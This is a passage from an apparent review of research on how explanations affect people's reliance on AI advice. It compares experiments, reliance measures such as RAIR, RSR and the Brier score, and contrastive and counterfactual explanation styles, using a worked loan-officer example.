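| Measure | Similar plates (inductive) | Ingredients (deductive) |
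|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's output trusted it more when it showed similar plates, and 62% preferred that version. People who had to make decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But they accepted 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations when it listed ingredients, compared with 37% when it showed similar plates. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the two styles.

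The simulation test did not detect this difference either. Participants predicted the AI equally well with both styles, so a researcher using only this test would have concluded that style did not matter. Trust ratings in the first experiment favoured the style that later helped people reject wrong advice, but ratings in the second experiment favoured the other style, and a researcher could not have known that the first ratings were the better guide.

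Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference. People predicting the AI's answer must study its explanations, while people judging a meal can skip them and accept the advice. Participants in the first experiment did rate the ingredient lists as more demanding. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions about meals while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, like the people who had only made predictions. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but the group was very small and the researchers did not measure attention directly.

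The explanations helped overall. Participants were right 46% of the time without advice, 68% with advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But participants would have done about as well by accepting everything the AI recommended. The groups without explanations were also small, although Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with the same main results.

### A transparent model of apartment prices

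Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed how well people understood a model while keeping its advice the same. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its estimate. The researchers chose the apartments so that both versions gave the same estimate for almost all of them.

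In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would estimate, then saw its estimate and gave their own. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed best. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. But people who saw the two-input formula followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

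The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad estimate than people who could not, even though seeing the formula should have helped them correct it. The same thing happened with the lower prices.

Two further experiments help explain why. When participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. In the last experiment, those who saw the formula again corrected less, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information and distracted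 them from the apartment. They add that participants who had just predicted the model's high estimate may have anchored on that number.

The two sets of experiments give reason to doubt that understanding an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong. In the meal experiments, people predicted the AI equally well with both explanation styles but rejected different shares of its wrong advice. In the apartment experiments, the people who could predict the model best were no better at correcting it, and sometimes worse. Seeing the formula gave them no advantage even when a warning or an earlier estimate removed the harm.

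Participants could correct the estimate for the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms only if they noticed that the apartment was odd and knew that few buyers would pay so much for a third bathroom there. They could not learn either from the formula. Both teams mostly tested lay people on unfamiliar cases with little at stake. A loan officer who has seen thousands of applications might notice an odd one without help, and a clear explanation could then show her how the system had handled it.

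## Measuring reliance and decision quality

Researchers test whether explanations help people use advice by giving participants cases with known answers and comparing their decisions with and without explanations. They can score the results in many ways, and the same explanation can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on the score they choose.

### Advice at once or after a first answer

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two protocols. In the concurrent protocol, participants see the advice with the case and decide once. In the sequential protocol, they answer before seeing the advice and may then change their answer.

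The concurrent protocol is closer to how many people work. A loan officer who opens an application, for example, may find the recommendation already on her screen. But if she follows it, researchers can't tell whether she would have made the same decision without it. Comparing her group with one that received no advice gives them an average effect, but not what she would have decided alone in a particular case.

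Schemmer and colleagues therefore use the sequential protocol. They also think the difference matters ethically, because it is worse if a physician gives up a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice than if she would have made the mistake without it.

However, asking for a first answer changes the task. Participants have already thought about the case, so they may notice mistakes they would otherwise have accepted. This happened when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices before seeing the model's estimate. Participants may also become attached to their first answer and give the advice too little weight.

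### The main measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions ÷ all decisions |
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions |
| Switching | First answers changed to match the advice ÷ cases where the first answer and the advice differed |
| Overreliance | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Underreliance | Right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations |
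| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong |
| Weight of advice | \|final estimate − first estimate\| ÷ \|advice − first estimate\| |
| Brier score | Average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not |
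| Synergy | Present if person and AI together do better than the better of the two alone |

Switching, weight of advice, RAIR and RSR all compare a participant's final answer with their initial one, so measuring them requires the sequential protocol. Researchers can calculate accuracy, agreement, overreliance and underreliance from final answers alone.

Weight of advice, a measure from research on advice between people, suits numerical estimates. Suppose an officer first puts Nora Lind's risk of default at 15%, sees the system's estimate of 31% and settles on 23%. She has moved 8 of the 16 points towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the system and 1 if she had adopted its estimate. Weight of advice does not measure whether the change made her estimate more accurate.

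The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted here as 1 for default and 0 for repayment, so lower is better. If the officer says 23% and Lind repays, the score is 0.23², or about 0.05. If Lind defaults, it is 0.77², or about 0.59. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the score were the absolute difference instead, an officer who believed the risk was 23% would do best on average by saying 0%. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) recommends asking for probabilities because they contain more information than a yes or no. For instance, counting right and wrong decisions would not detect an explanation that made the officer more confident in a wrong answer she had already given.

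On a yes/no question, people who follow right advice or reject wrong advice always answer correctly, so their rate of appropriate reliance equals their accuracy. This is why the appropriate reliance score could rise in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* even though participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%).

### A task with 100 cases

Suppose a loan officer judges whether each of 100 past applicants repaid, once before and once after seeing an algorithm's advice. In one version she sees only the algorithm's answer, and in the other she also sees an explanation. When the algorithm's answer matches her first one, she always keeps it.

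| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, no explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 11 | 16 |
| Only the officer right | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Alone, the officer would be right in 70 cases and the AI in 80. An officer who could tell perfectly when to switch would be right in 92, since only the eight cases where both were wrong would be lost. A researcher could draw quite different conclusions from the same data:

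| Measure | No explanation | With explanation | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% | The explanation made no difference |
| Agreement | 80% | 90% | It increased reliance |
| Switching | 14 of 34 (41%) | 24 of 34 (71%) | It was persuasive |
| Overreliance | 11 of 20 (55%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | It did harm |
| Underreliance | 11 of 80 (14%) | 6 of 80 (8%) | It helped |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.73 | It helped her correct her mistakes |
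| RSR | 0.75 | 0.33 | It talked her out of right answers |
| Synergy | No | No | The AI would do better alone |

Each of these conclusions describes part of what happened. The explanation made the officer accept more advice but did not help her choose which advice to accept. It led to ten more switches, five to right answers and five to wrong ones. Without it, she had rejected 20 recommendations, 11 of which were right. If she had accepted ten of those 20 at random, she would also have gained about as many right answers as she lost.

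A researcher can see this by reading RAIR and RSR together. Without the explanation, the officer switched in 50% of the cases where only the AI was right and in 25% of those where only she was right. With the explanation, she switched in 73% and 67% respectively, so she had almost stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of case.

Schoeffer and colleagues study this using only final decisions, by calculating how accurate people would be if they accepted the same share of advice at random. If a system is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts 80% of its advice at random would be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Someone who accepts 90% at random would be right in 74%. The officer's 78% is therefore 10 points better than random acceptance without the explanation but only 4 points better with it. But she also gets credit for cases in which she agreed with the AI from the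 start, so the comparison mixes her skill at judging loans with her skill at judging advice.

Researchers also disagree on when reliance is excessive. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, mention three criteria. One is that people accept a larger share of the advice than the system gets right. The officer meets this criterion with the explanation, since she accepts 90% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. Another is that people accept wrong advice more often than right advice, which she does not do in either version. The strictest criterion covers only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, and is met when people abandon their own right answers more often than their wrong ones. She does not do that either, although with the explanation she abandons 67% of her right answers and 73% of her wrong ones.

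A similar pattern occurred with real participants. Casolin and colleagues found that explanations with examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features. But RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower among participants who saw examples than among those who saw no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the effects could be large or very small.

### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

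Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed RAIR and RSR, used them in an experiment with 200 people, one of whom they later excluded. For each of 16 hotel reviews, participants judged whether it was genuine or fake, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The fake reviews came from an existing collection and were written by people whom researchers had hired. For half of the participants, highlighting also showed which words had influenced the AI, in which direction and how strongly.

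The AI was normally right about 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. They told participants roughly how the AI worked but not how accurate it was.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

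The increase in RAIR was just significant (p = .05), but the small fall in RSR was not. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting reduced underreliance and did not simply make people accept more advice, since that would also have lowered RSR. They also interpret the high RSR among people who saw only advice as a sign that this group could recognise wrong advice.

The second interpretation is doubtful. An RSR of 71.9% means that people gave up a right answer 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong one (29.6%). They probably kept their right answers because they seldom changed any answer. With highlighting, the two rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, so these participants distinguished somewhat between right and wrong advice. Consistent with this, accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points after advice alone, a significant difference.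 But people with highlighting were not significantly more accurate than they had been on their own, so there was no synergy.

The highlighting did not affect how much participants trusted the AI. Participants who trusted it more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

Low RAIR was also less of a failure than it seems, because ignoring all of the AI's advice would have been better than following all of it. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 50% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues add that asking participants to answer before they saw the advice may have made them reluctant to switch.

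### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance rather than just how much advice people accepted. They found 22 and grouped them by the method used to classify each decision. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence led to a better or worse result.

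| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
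| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The views differ most when the person and the AI make the same mistake. The traditional view counts this as overreliance, even though the advice only confirmed what the person already thought. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because there is no way to know whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The dominance view oddly describes accepting a useful correction as "beneficial over-reliance".

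These choices can change the results considerably. In the 100-case example without an explanation, the officer accepted wrong advice in 11 of 20 cases, an overreliance of 55%. Leaving out the eight cases where she and the AI were both wrong from the start makes it 3 of 12, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those three cases by all 34 initial disagreements, which makes it 9%. A reader who compared overreliance across experiments without checking the formulas could conclude that people behaved differently when only the calculations differed.

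Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight of those also measured underreliance. In the 100-case example, a researcher who measured only overreliance would report the harm from the explanation but miss the five mistakes it helped the officer correct. Ten studies used RAIR and nine used RSR. Twenty used a sequential protocol in at least one experiment, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from people who had given their own answer before seeing the advice.

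### Comparison with a rational reader

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that defining appropriate reliance as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice can lead to contradictions. The loan officer with the explanation was right in 78 cases and would have been right in 80 by always following the AI, which suggests she relied on it too little. But 16 of her 22 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she relied on it too much.

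Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare the person with a hypothetical rational reader who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the advice. This reader knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and picks the better one.

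The comparison uses four scores. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always keeping one's own first answer, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score the rational reader would achieve. The third score is the person's actual score, and the fourth is the best the rational reader could achieve while switching exactly as often as the person did. The fourth score is never below the actual score or above the benchmark, but it can be below the baseline. For example, it would be 70 if the officer never switched.

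| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Benchmark | 92 | 92 |
| Best score with the same number of switches | 84 | 90 |
| Actual score | 78 | 78 |
| Reliance loss (benchmark minus best score with the same switches) | 8 | 2 |
| Discrimination loss (best score with the same switches minus actual score) | 6 | 12 |

Without the explanation, the officer switched 14 times. Even if all 14 had been among the 22 cases where only the AI was right, she would have reached 84, so she lost eight points by switching too seldom. With the explanation, she switched 24 times, close to the ideal 22, but often in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 12 points, so that they can compare experiments. The officer's reliance loss falls from 0.67 to 0.17, and her discrimination loss rises from 0.50 to 1.00.

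The two losses call for different remedies. People who switch too seldom may need to know how accurate the AI is, while those who switch in the wrong cases need help recognising its mistakes. Explanations are supposed to help with the second problem.

The benchmark of 92 assumes that the applications contain enough information to identify every AI mistake. If nothing in them distinguished the 12 cases where the officer was right from the 22 where the AI was right, the rational reader would always follow the AI and score 80. The officer's 78 would then be close to the best possible score. In real experiments, every review or personal profile may be unique, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the benchmark by treating the outcomes as fully predictable. They then checked their conclusions against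 a lower limit, which they calculated by grouping similar cases.

They also point out that an explanation would not help the rational reader, because the system derives it from the case and the advice, which she already has and understands perfectly. Explanations can therefore help only because real readers overlook or misunderstand things. A real loan officer also does not know exactly how applications, advice and outcomes are related, and she could learn something about that from an explanation that shows what happened to similar borrowers.

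Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task. The rational reader gained very little from seeing people's own answers, so no explanation could have produced much synergy.

In a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the rational reader would have, but that this accounted for little of the loss in performance, most of which came from following the AI in the wrong cases.

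The remaining experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, compared the two protocols. Participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and some answered before they saw the AI's prediction. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their reliance closer to the right amount without helping them recognise which advice was wrong.

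### What participants need to know

Comparing participants with a rational reader is fair only if participants have the information the rational reader would need. They need to know what they can choose, what might happen, how the researchers will score each result, and enough about the probabilities to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments don't provide this information.

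The scoring matters because the best decision can turn out badly. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. In one version, booking a flight earns $0.50 if it is punctual and loses $1 if it is late. Declining loses $0.50 if the flight is punctual and earns $0.80 if it is late. At a 40% risk of delay, booking loses 10 cents on average and declining gains 2 cents. Participants should therefore decline, although the flight will probably be punctual. A researcher who judged choices only by their outcomes would count declining as a mistake six times out of ten.

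The probabilities are harder to convey. In another version of the flight experiment, participants know that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. When it predicts a delay, the chance that the flight will be late is 80% if half of all flights are late, but only about 31% if one in ten is. Participants who do not know how often flights are late cannot work out whether to follow the advice, so the researchers cannot say that they relied on it too much.

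Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions with AI advice. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition. Participants in the other 29 may have made real mistakes, but they may also have been guessing at facts that only the researchers knew.

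The hotel review experiment has this problem because participants did not know that half of the advice would be wrong, and their only chance to gauge the AI's accuracy was two practice reviews with feedback. Randomly assigning the explanations still allows a fair comparison between the two groups, since both lacked the same information. But it is harder to say whether either group relied on the AI too little.

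When participants have the necessary information, researchers can look for where they go wrong. A loan officer might have a mistaken idea of how often applicants default, misread the explanation, fail to revise her beliefs enough, or choose badly given what she believes. A clearer explanation might prevent the misreading, but it would not by itself correct a mistaken idea of the default rate.

### Pay and lay participants

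The people in these experiments mostly have an interest in finishing, unlike a bank, which has a financial interest in whether a borrower repays. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed how researchers paid crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for money, in 97 studies of decisions with AI. In 41 of them, researchers mentioned a fixed payment but no bonus. They usually did not explain how they chose the amount.

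Participants who receive a fixed payment earn no more for studying an explanation than for ignoring it, and accepting the advice is often the fastest way to finish. Bonuses may be too small to change this. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer, so a participant who became 10 percentage points more accurate would have earned only about 19 cents more. Where explanations had weak effects in such experiments, this may be partly because participants had little to gain from reading them.

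A bonus can also reward the wrong behaviour. Researchers might pay the same amount for every right answer but judge participants by the money a bank would have made. A default usually costs a lender more than a missed loan, so participants who maximise their bonus will approve some applicants whom the bank should reject. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate them. The rules can differ if participants state probabilities and are paid under a proper scoring rule, because it rewards them for reporting their honest beliefs, to which researchers can then apply other rules.

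In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people. About 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Lack of expertise makes reliance measures harder to interpret. RSR, for example, measures how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, but people who barely do better than chance, like those judging hotel reviews, are often right by luck. They have no good reason to keep a lucky answer, so a high RSR among them may reflect stubbornness. An experienced loan officer more often has a reason for her right answers, so a high RSR is better evidence that she can recognise wrong advice.

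## Explanations that compare options

People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, so explanations that compare options should take a familiar form. These include contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and evidence for and against an option. Researchers have tested whether such comparisons help readers use advice better or only make them more satisfied with it.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

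A contrastive explanation compares two possible outputs for the same case. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that recommends medication A to a doctor who had medication B in mind. The system explains that B has the shorter treatment but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other medicines, so the doctor learns what each medicine offers this patient. A counterfactual explanation compares two versions of the inputs. It might state that the system would have recommended B for an otherwise identical patient who was not taking a blood thinner.

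When a system can give only two outputs, the styles are nearly the same. If the bank's system can advise only approval or rejection, the question "why reject Nora Lind rather than approve her?" has one possible foil, approval, and the obvious way to answer is to name the inputs that would have led to it. The loan officer could learn from either style that Lind was rejected because of her existing debts. The styles differ more when there is a third option, such as a smaller loan. The officer may then know that debt payments of $400 would have led to approval, but not why the system advised rejection rather than a $10,000 loan.

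### Predicting what the reader would have chosen

A contrastive explanation compares a recommendation with an alternative, called the foil. Many systems use the alternative that the model ranks closest to its recommendation, which may not be the one the person had in mind. Asking people for their own choice first would solve this, but they tend to dislike receiving advice after they have decided. Buçinca and colleagues therefore built a system that predicts what a person would choose and explains why the AI's choice is better.

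They tested it on a task in which participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The system has four modules:

1. A task model recommends an exercise. It scores each exercise on intensity, goals and preferences, with weights learned from the choices of an exercise scientist. For Natalie it recommends pilates.
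2. A human model uses the same scoring system, but with weights learned from the choices of lay people. It predicts that most people would choose resistance training, which becomes the foil.
3. A contrast module finds where the two exercises differ. For each aspect of the task, it subtracts the foil's weighted score from that of the recommended exercise, using the expert's weights. A positive result favours the recommendation and a negative one favours the foil.
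4. A presentation module passes the differences to a language model (GPT-4), which turns them into prose and adds everyday facts, for instance that pilates lengthens muscles.

The resulting explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It omits everything the two exercises have in common. Buçinca and colleagues compared it with a conventional explanation, which they call unilateral. This included all the reasons for pilates and no alternative.

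The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Everyone completed five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more alone. Performance on the last five, adjusted for how well participants had started, measured how much skill they had gained.

| Support during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
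| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

Participants who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). They learned 0.65 standard deviations more than participants who had no AI support. This second figure may be somewhat too high, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants with AI support who scored below 20% but describe no such rule for the group without it.

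The benefit of predicting the foil was less clear. The advantage over a random foil was 0.26 standard deviations and only marginally significant (p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise from a list of seven is usually a sensible suggestion, and that their model predicted the average person's answer rather than the individual's. Participants who saw contrasts with their own answers did not learn significantly more than those who saw unilateral explanations, even though these contrasts should have been the most relevant.

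Decisions made with the AI's help did not improve. Participants were right 56% of the time with a predicted foil, 57% when the AI responded to their own answer and 58% with unilateral explanations. They would have been right 71% of the time by accepting every recommendation. Participants who saw a contrast learned something about choosing exercises, but they accepted wrong advice as often as the other participants.

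The design made wrong advice hard to reject. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, so participants read a comparison of two poor choices and picked the better one. In real use, the foil would sometimes be the right answer, because people are sometimes right when the AI is wrong. The system would then argue against the correct option, which never happened in the experiment. Results from the group that answered first hint at what might happen. Answering first usually makes people less likely to accept wrong advice, but it did not here, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a reply aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive.

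Participants who saw a foil before deciding felt freer to make their own choice than those given unilateral explanations, whether the foil was predicted or random. Those who received a critique of their own answer felt less competent and less connected to the AI than the other groups with AI support. None of these feelings, including competence, predicted who learned. Participants who felt more connected to the AI, measured on a scale that included trust, were somewhat more accurate (r = .26) but also accepted more of its wrong advice (r = .22), as Schemmer and colleagues had found for trust with hotel reviews.

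The predicted foil also helped people more when they were more willing to consider opposing views. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about this willingness answered 52% of the final tasks correctly, while those who scored low answered 42% correctly.

### Preferences for complete and selective explanations

If people explain things by contrast and selection, they may prefer AI explanations that do the same. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn et al., 2025) tested this with 698 lay people in the United States. Each read one of six scenarios, such as a bank's loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of the same decision. One explanation gave every cause. Three were short and contrastive, comparing the person with a hypothetical version of themselves, with someone who had received the opposite outcome, or with their own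 past. The other two described people with the same outcome, one briefly and the other in full.

Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust, and liked it best. The brief description of a similar person came last. But contrasts did well in some situations. When an app predicted a late arrival, participants valued a comparison with their usual, snow-free journey about as much as the complete explanation. When a bank had refused a loan, they preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant.

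In the loan scenario, Jane, a retired customer who had always managed her money carefully, did not expect a refusal. This fits Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people ask contrastive questions mainly when something surprises them. The scenario is weaker evidence about loan officers, who need explanations for a different purpose.

In their comments, about a fifth of the participants judged explanations partly by whether the factors cited were ones they already considered important. In the loan scenario, for example, some wrote that income or employment was what mattered. This is another reason for caution, because people who judge this way will like an explanation that matches their criteria whether or not the advice is right. Ahn and colleagues measured only preferences for explanations, and participants had no decisions to make.

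### Causal and counterfactual explanations

The psychologist Ruth Byrne and her colleagues have compared counterfactuals with plain causal statements. According to the theory behind their work, people who hear "she passed because she had extra time" first imagine one possibility, in which she had the time and passed. People who hear "if she had had extra time, she would have passed" imagine both that possibility and what actually happened, which is that she had no extra time and failed. Eye-tracking experiments support this theory, since people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both possibilities. Counterfactuals should therefore give readers more to reason with but require more effort.

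*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested this with a simulated app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units drunk, duration of drinking, weight, gender and whether the person had eaten. The 127 participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people and learned after each prediction whether they were right. With this feedback, one group read counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank four units, and a third read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

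| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Participants who read counterfactuals predicted the app's output significantly better than those who read no explanation, though only by 4.6 percentage points. They did not predict it significantly better than those who read causal explanations, but they were clearly more satisfied and more trusting than that group.

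The counterfactual explanations also gave readers more information than the causal ones. If readers learn that John would have been under the limit had he drunk three units, they know roughly where the limit lies for him, while "because he drank four units" adds little to what they can already see. Warren and colleagues think this may be why the causal explanations were so unpopular.

An earlier experiment described in the same paper found a wider gap between how well people felt they understood a system and how well they performed with it. People using a simulated app for insulin doses said they understood it better when it gave contrastive rules. But they predicted its advice no better than people who got no explanations, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

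The kind of input also mattered. With every type of explanation, participants improved between the two halves of the alcohol experiment on questions about gender and about whether the person had eaten, but not on units, weight or duration. Gender and eating had only two values each, while weight had 36 and duration 60, so the other inputs may have been harder to learn because they had more values. Warren and colleagues suggest that an applicant may find it easier to understand that her credit score must go from bad to good than from 3.4 to 4.6. If a bank told Lind to get her debts from "high" to "moderate", the advice would be easier to understand, but she would no longer know how much to pay off.

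In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) made the two kinds of explanation more alike. The counterfactuals mentioned "fewer units" without a number, and the causal explanations mentioned "few units". They also added an unfamiliar version of the task, in which an app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. This version kept the same numbers but used technical terms in place of weight, alcohol and food.

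In the first experiment, 177 people rated explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's answers to 16 new ones. They found counterfactual explanations more helpful, but predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. Familiarity with the topic affected accuracy more, with participants predicting correctly 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals.

A second experiment, with 173 people, had the same first half, but participants then imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals made more correct decisions. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactual explanations help more when people decide for themselves, because people use counterfactuals in daily life mainly to prepare for their own future choices.

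However, counterfactuals helped when the correct answer was that it was safe to go ahead, while causal explanations helped when it was unsafe. In both situations the better explanation mentioned the danger, as in "she would have been over the limit if she had not eaten" and "he was over the limit because he had not eaten". The apparent benefit of counterfactual form may therefore come largely from mentioning a bad outcome.

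In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the app was always wrong and its explanations reversed the true relationships, so that drinking less supposedly put a person over the limit. When the subject was alcohol, participants' knowledge of it protected them from being misled. They rated the explanations as unhelpful, and their own later decisions matched the app's false answers only 43% of the time, compared with 53% when the subject was chemicals. Whether the false explanation was causal or counterfactual made no significant difference.

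Participants in all these experiments made their test decisions after the app's advice had disappeared. The experiments measured what people had learned from explanations, which is related to, but different from, their ability to judge advice. Celar and Byrne describe counterfactuals as persuasive, since people like them and sometimes move their decisions closer to the AI's after reading them.

Readers can also mistake a counterfactual about the system for a claim about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, point out that people regularly use counterfactuals to express causes, whereas most AI systems capture only associations. The bank's system would have advised approval if Lind's monthly debt payments had been $400, but moving money around to reduce those payments wouldn't necessarily make her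 more likely to repay.

### Weighing evidence without a recommendation

The explanations so far all justify a recommendation. Miller bases evaluative AI, his proposal to drop the recommendation, on research into how people decide. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) summarizes this research as showing that decision-makers quickly narrow the options to a few plausible ones and then look for reasons for and against each. A system can support this by ruling out unlikely options and supplying evidence on the rest, while the person chooses which options to examine and when. Miller intends this approach for decisions that are rare and important enough to justify the effort.

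Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working system by using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h) ]

where P(e | h) is the probability of finding e if h is true. The weight is positive if e is more common when h is true, negative if it is less common, and zero if e makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also the amount by which e changes the logarithm of the odds of h. If the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the outcome is given, their weights can simply be added up.

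Take the hypothesis that Lind will default. Suppose that 15% of the bank's past borrowers defaulted, and that its records show the following:

| Evidence | Share of defaulters | Share of those who repaid | Weight for default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments of about $900 a month | 45% | 25% | +0.59 |
| Less than a year in current job | 32% | 20% | +0.47 |
| Term of 60 months | 39% | 30% | +0.26 |
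| Amount of about $18,000 | 24% | 20% | +0.18 |
| Income of about $42,000 | 20% | 20% | 0.00 |
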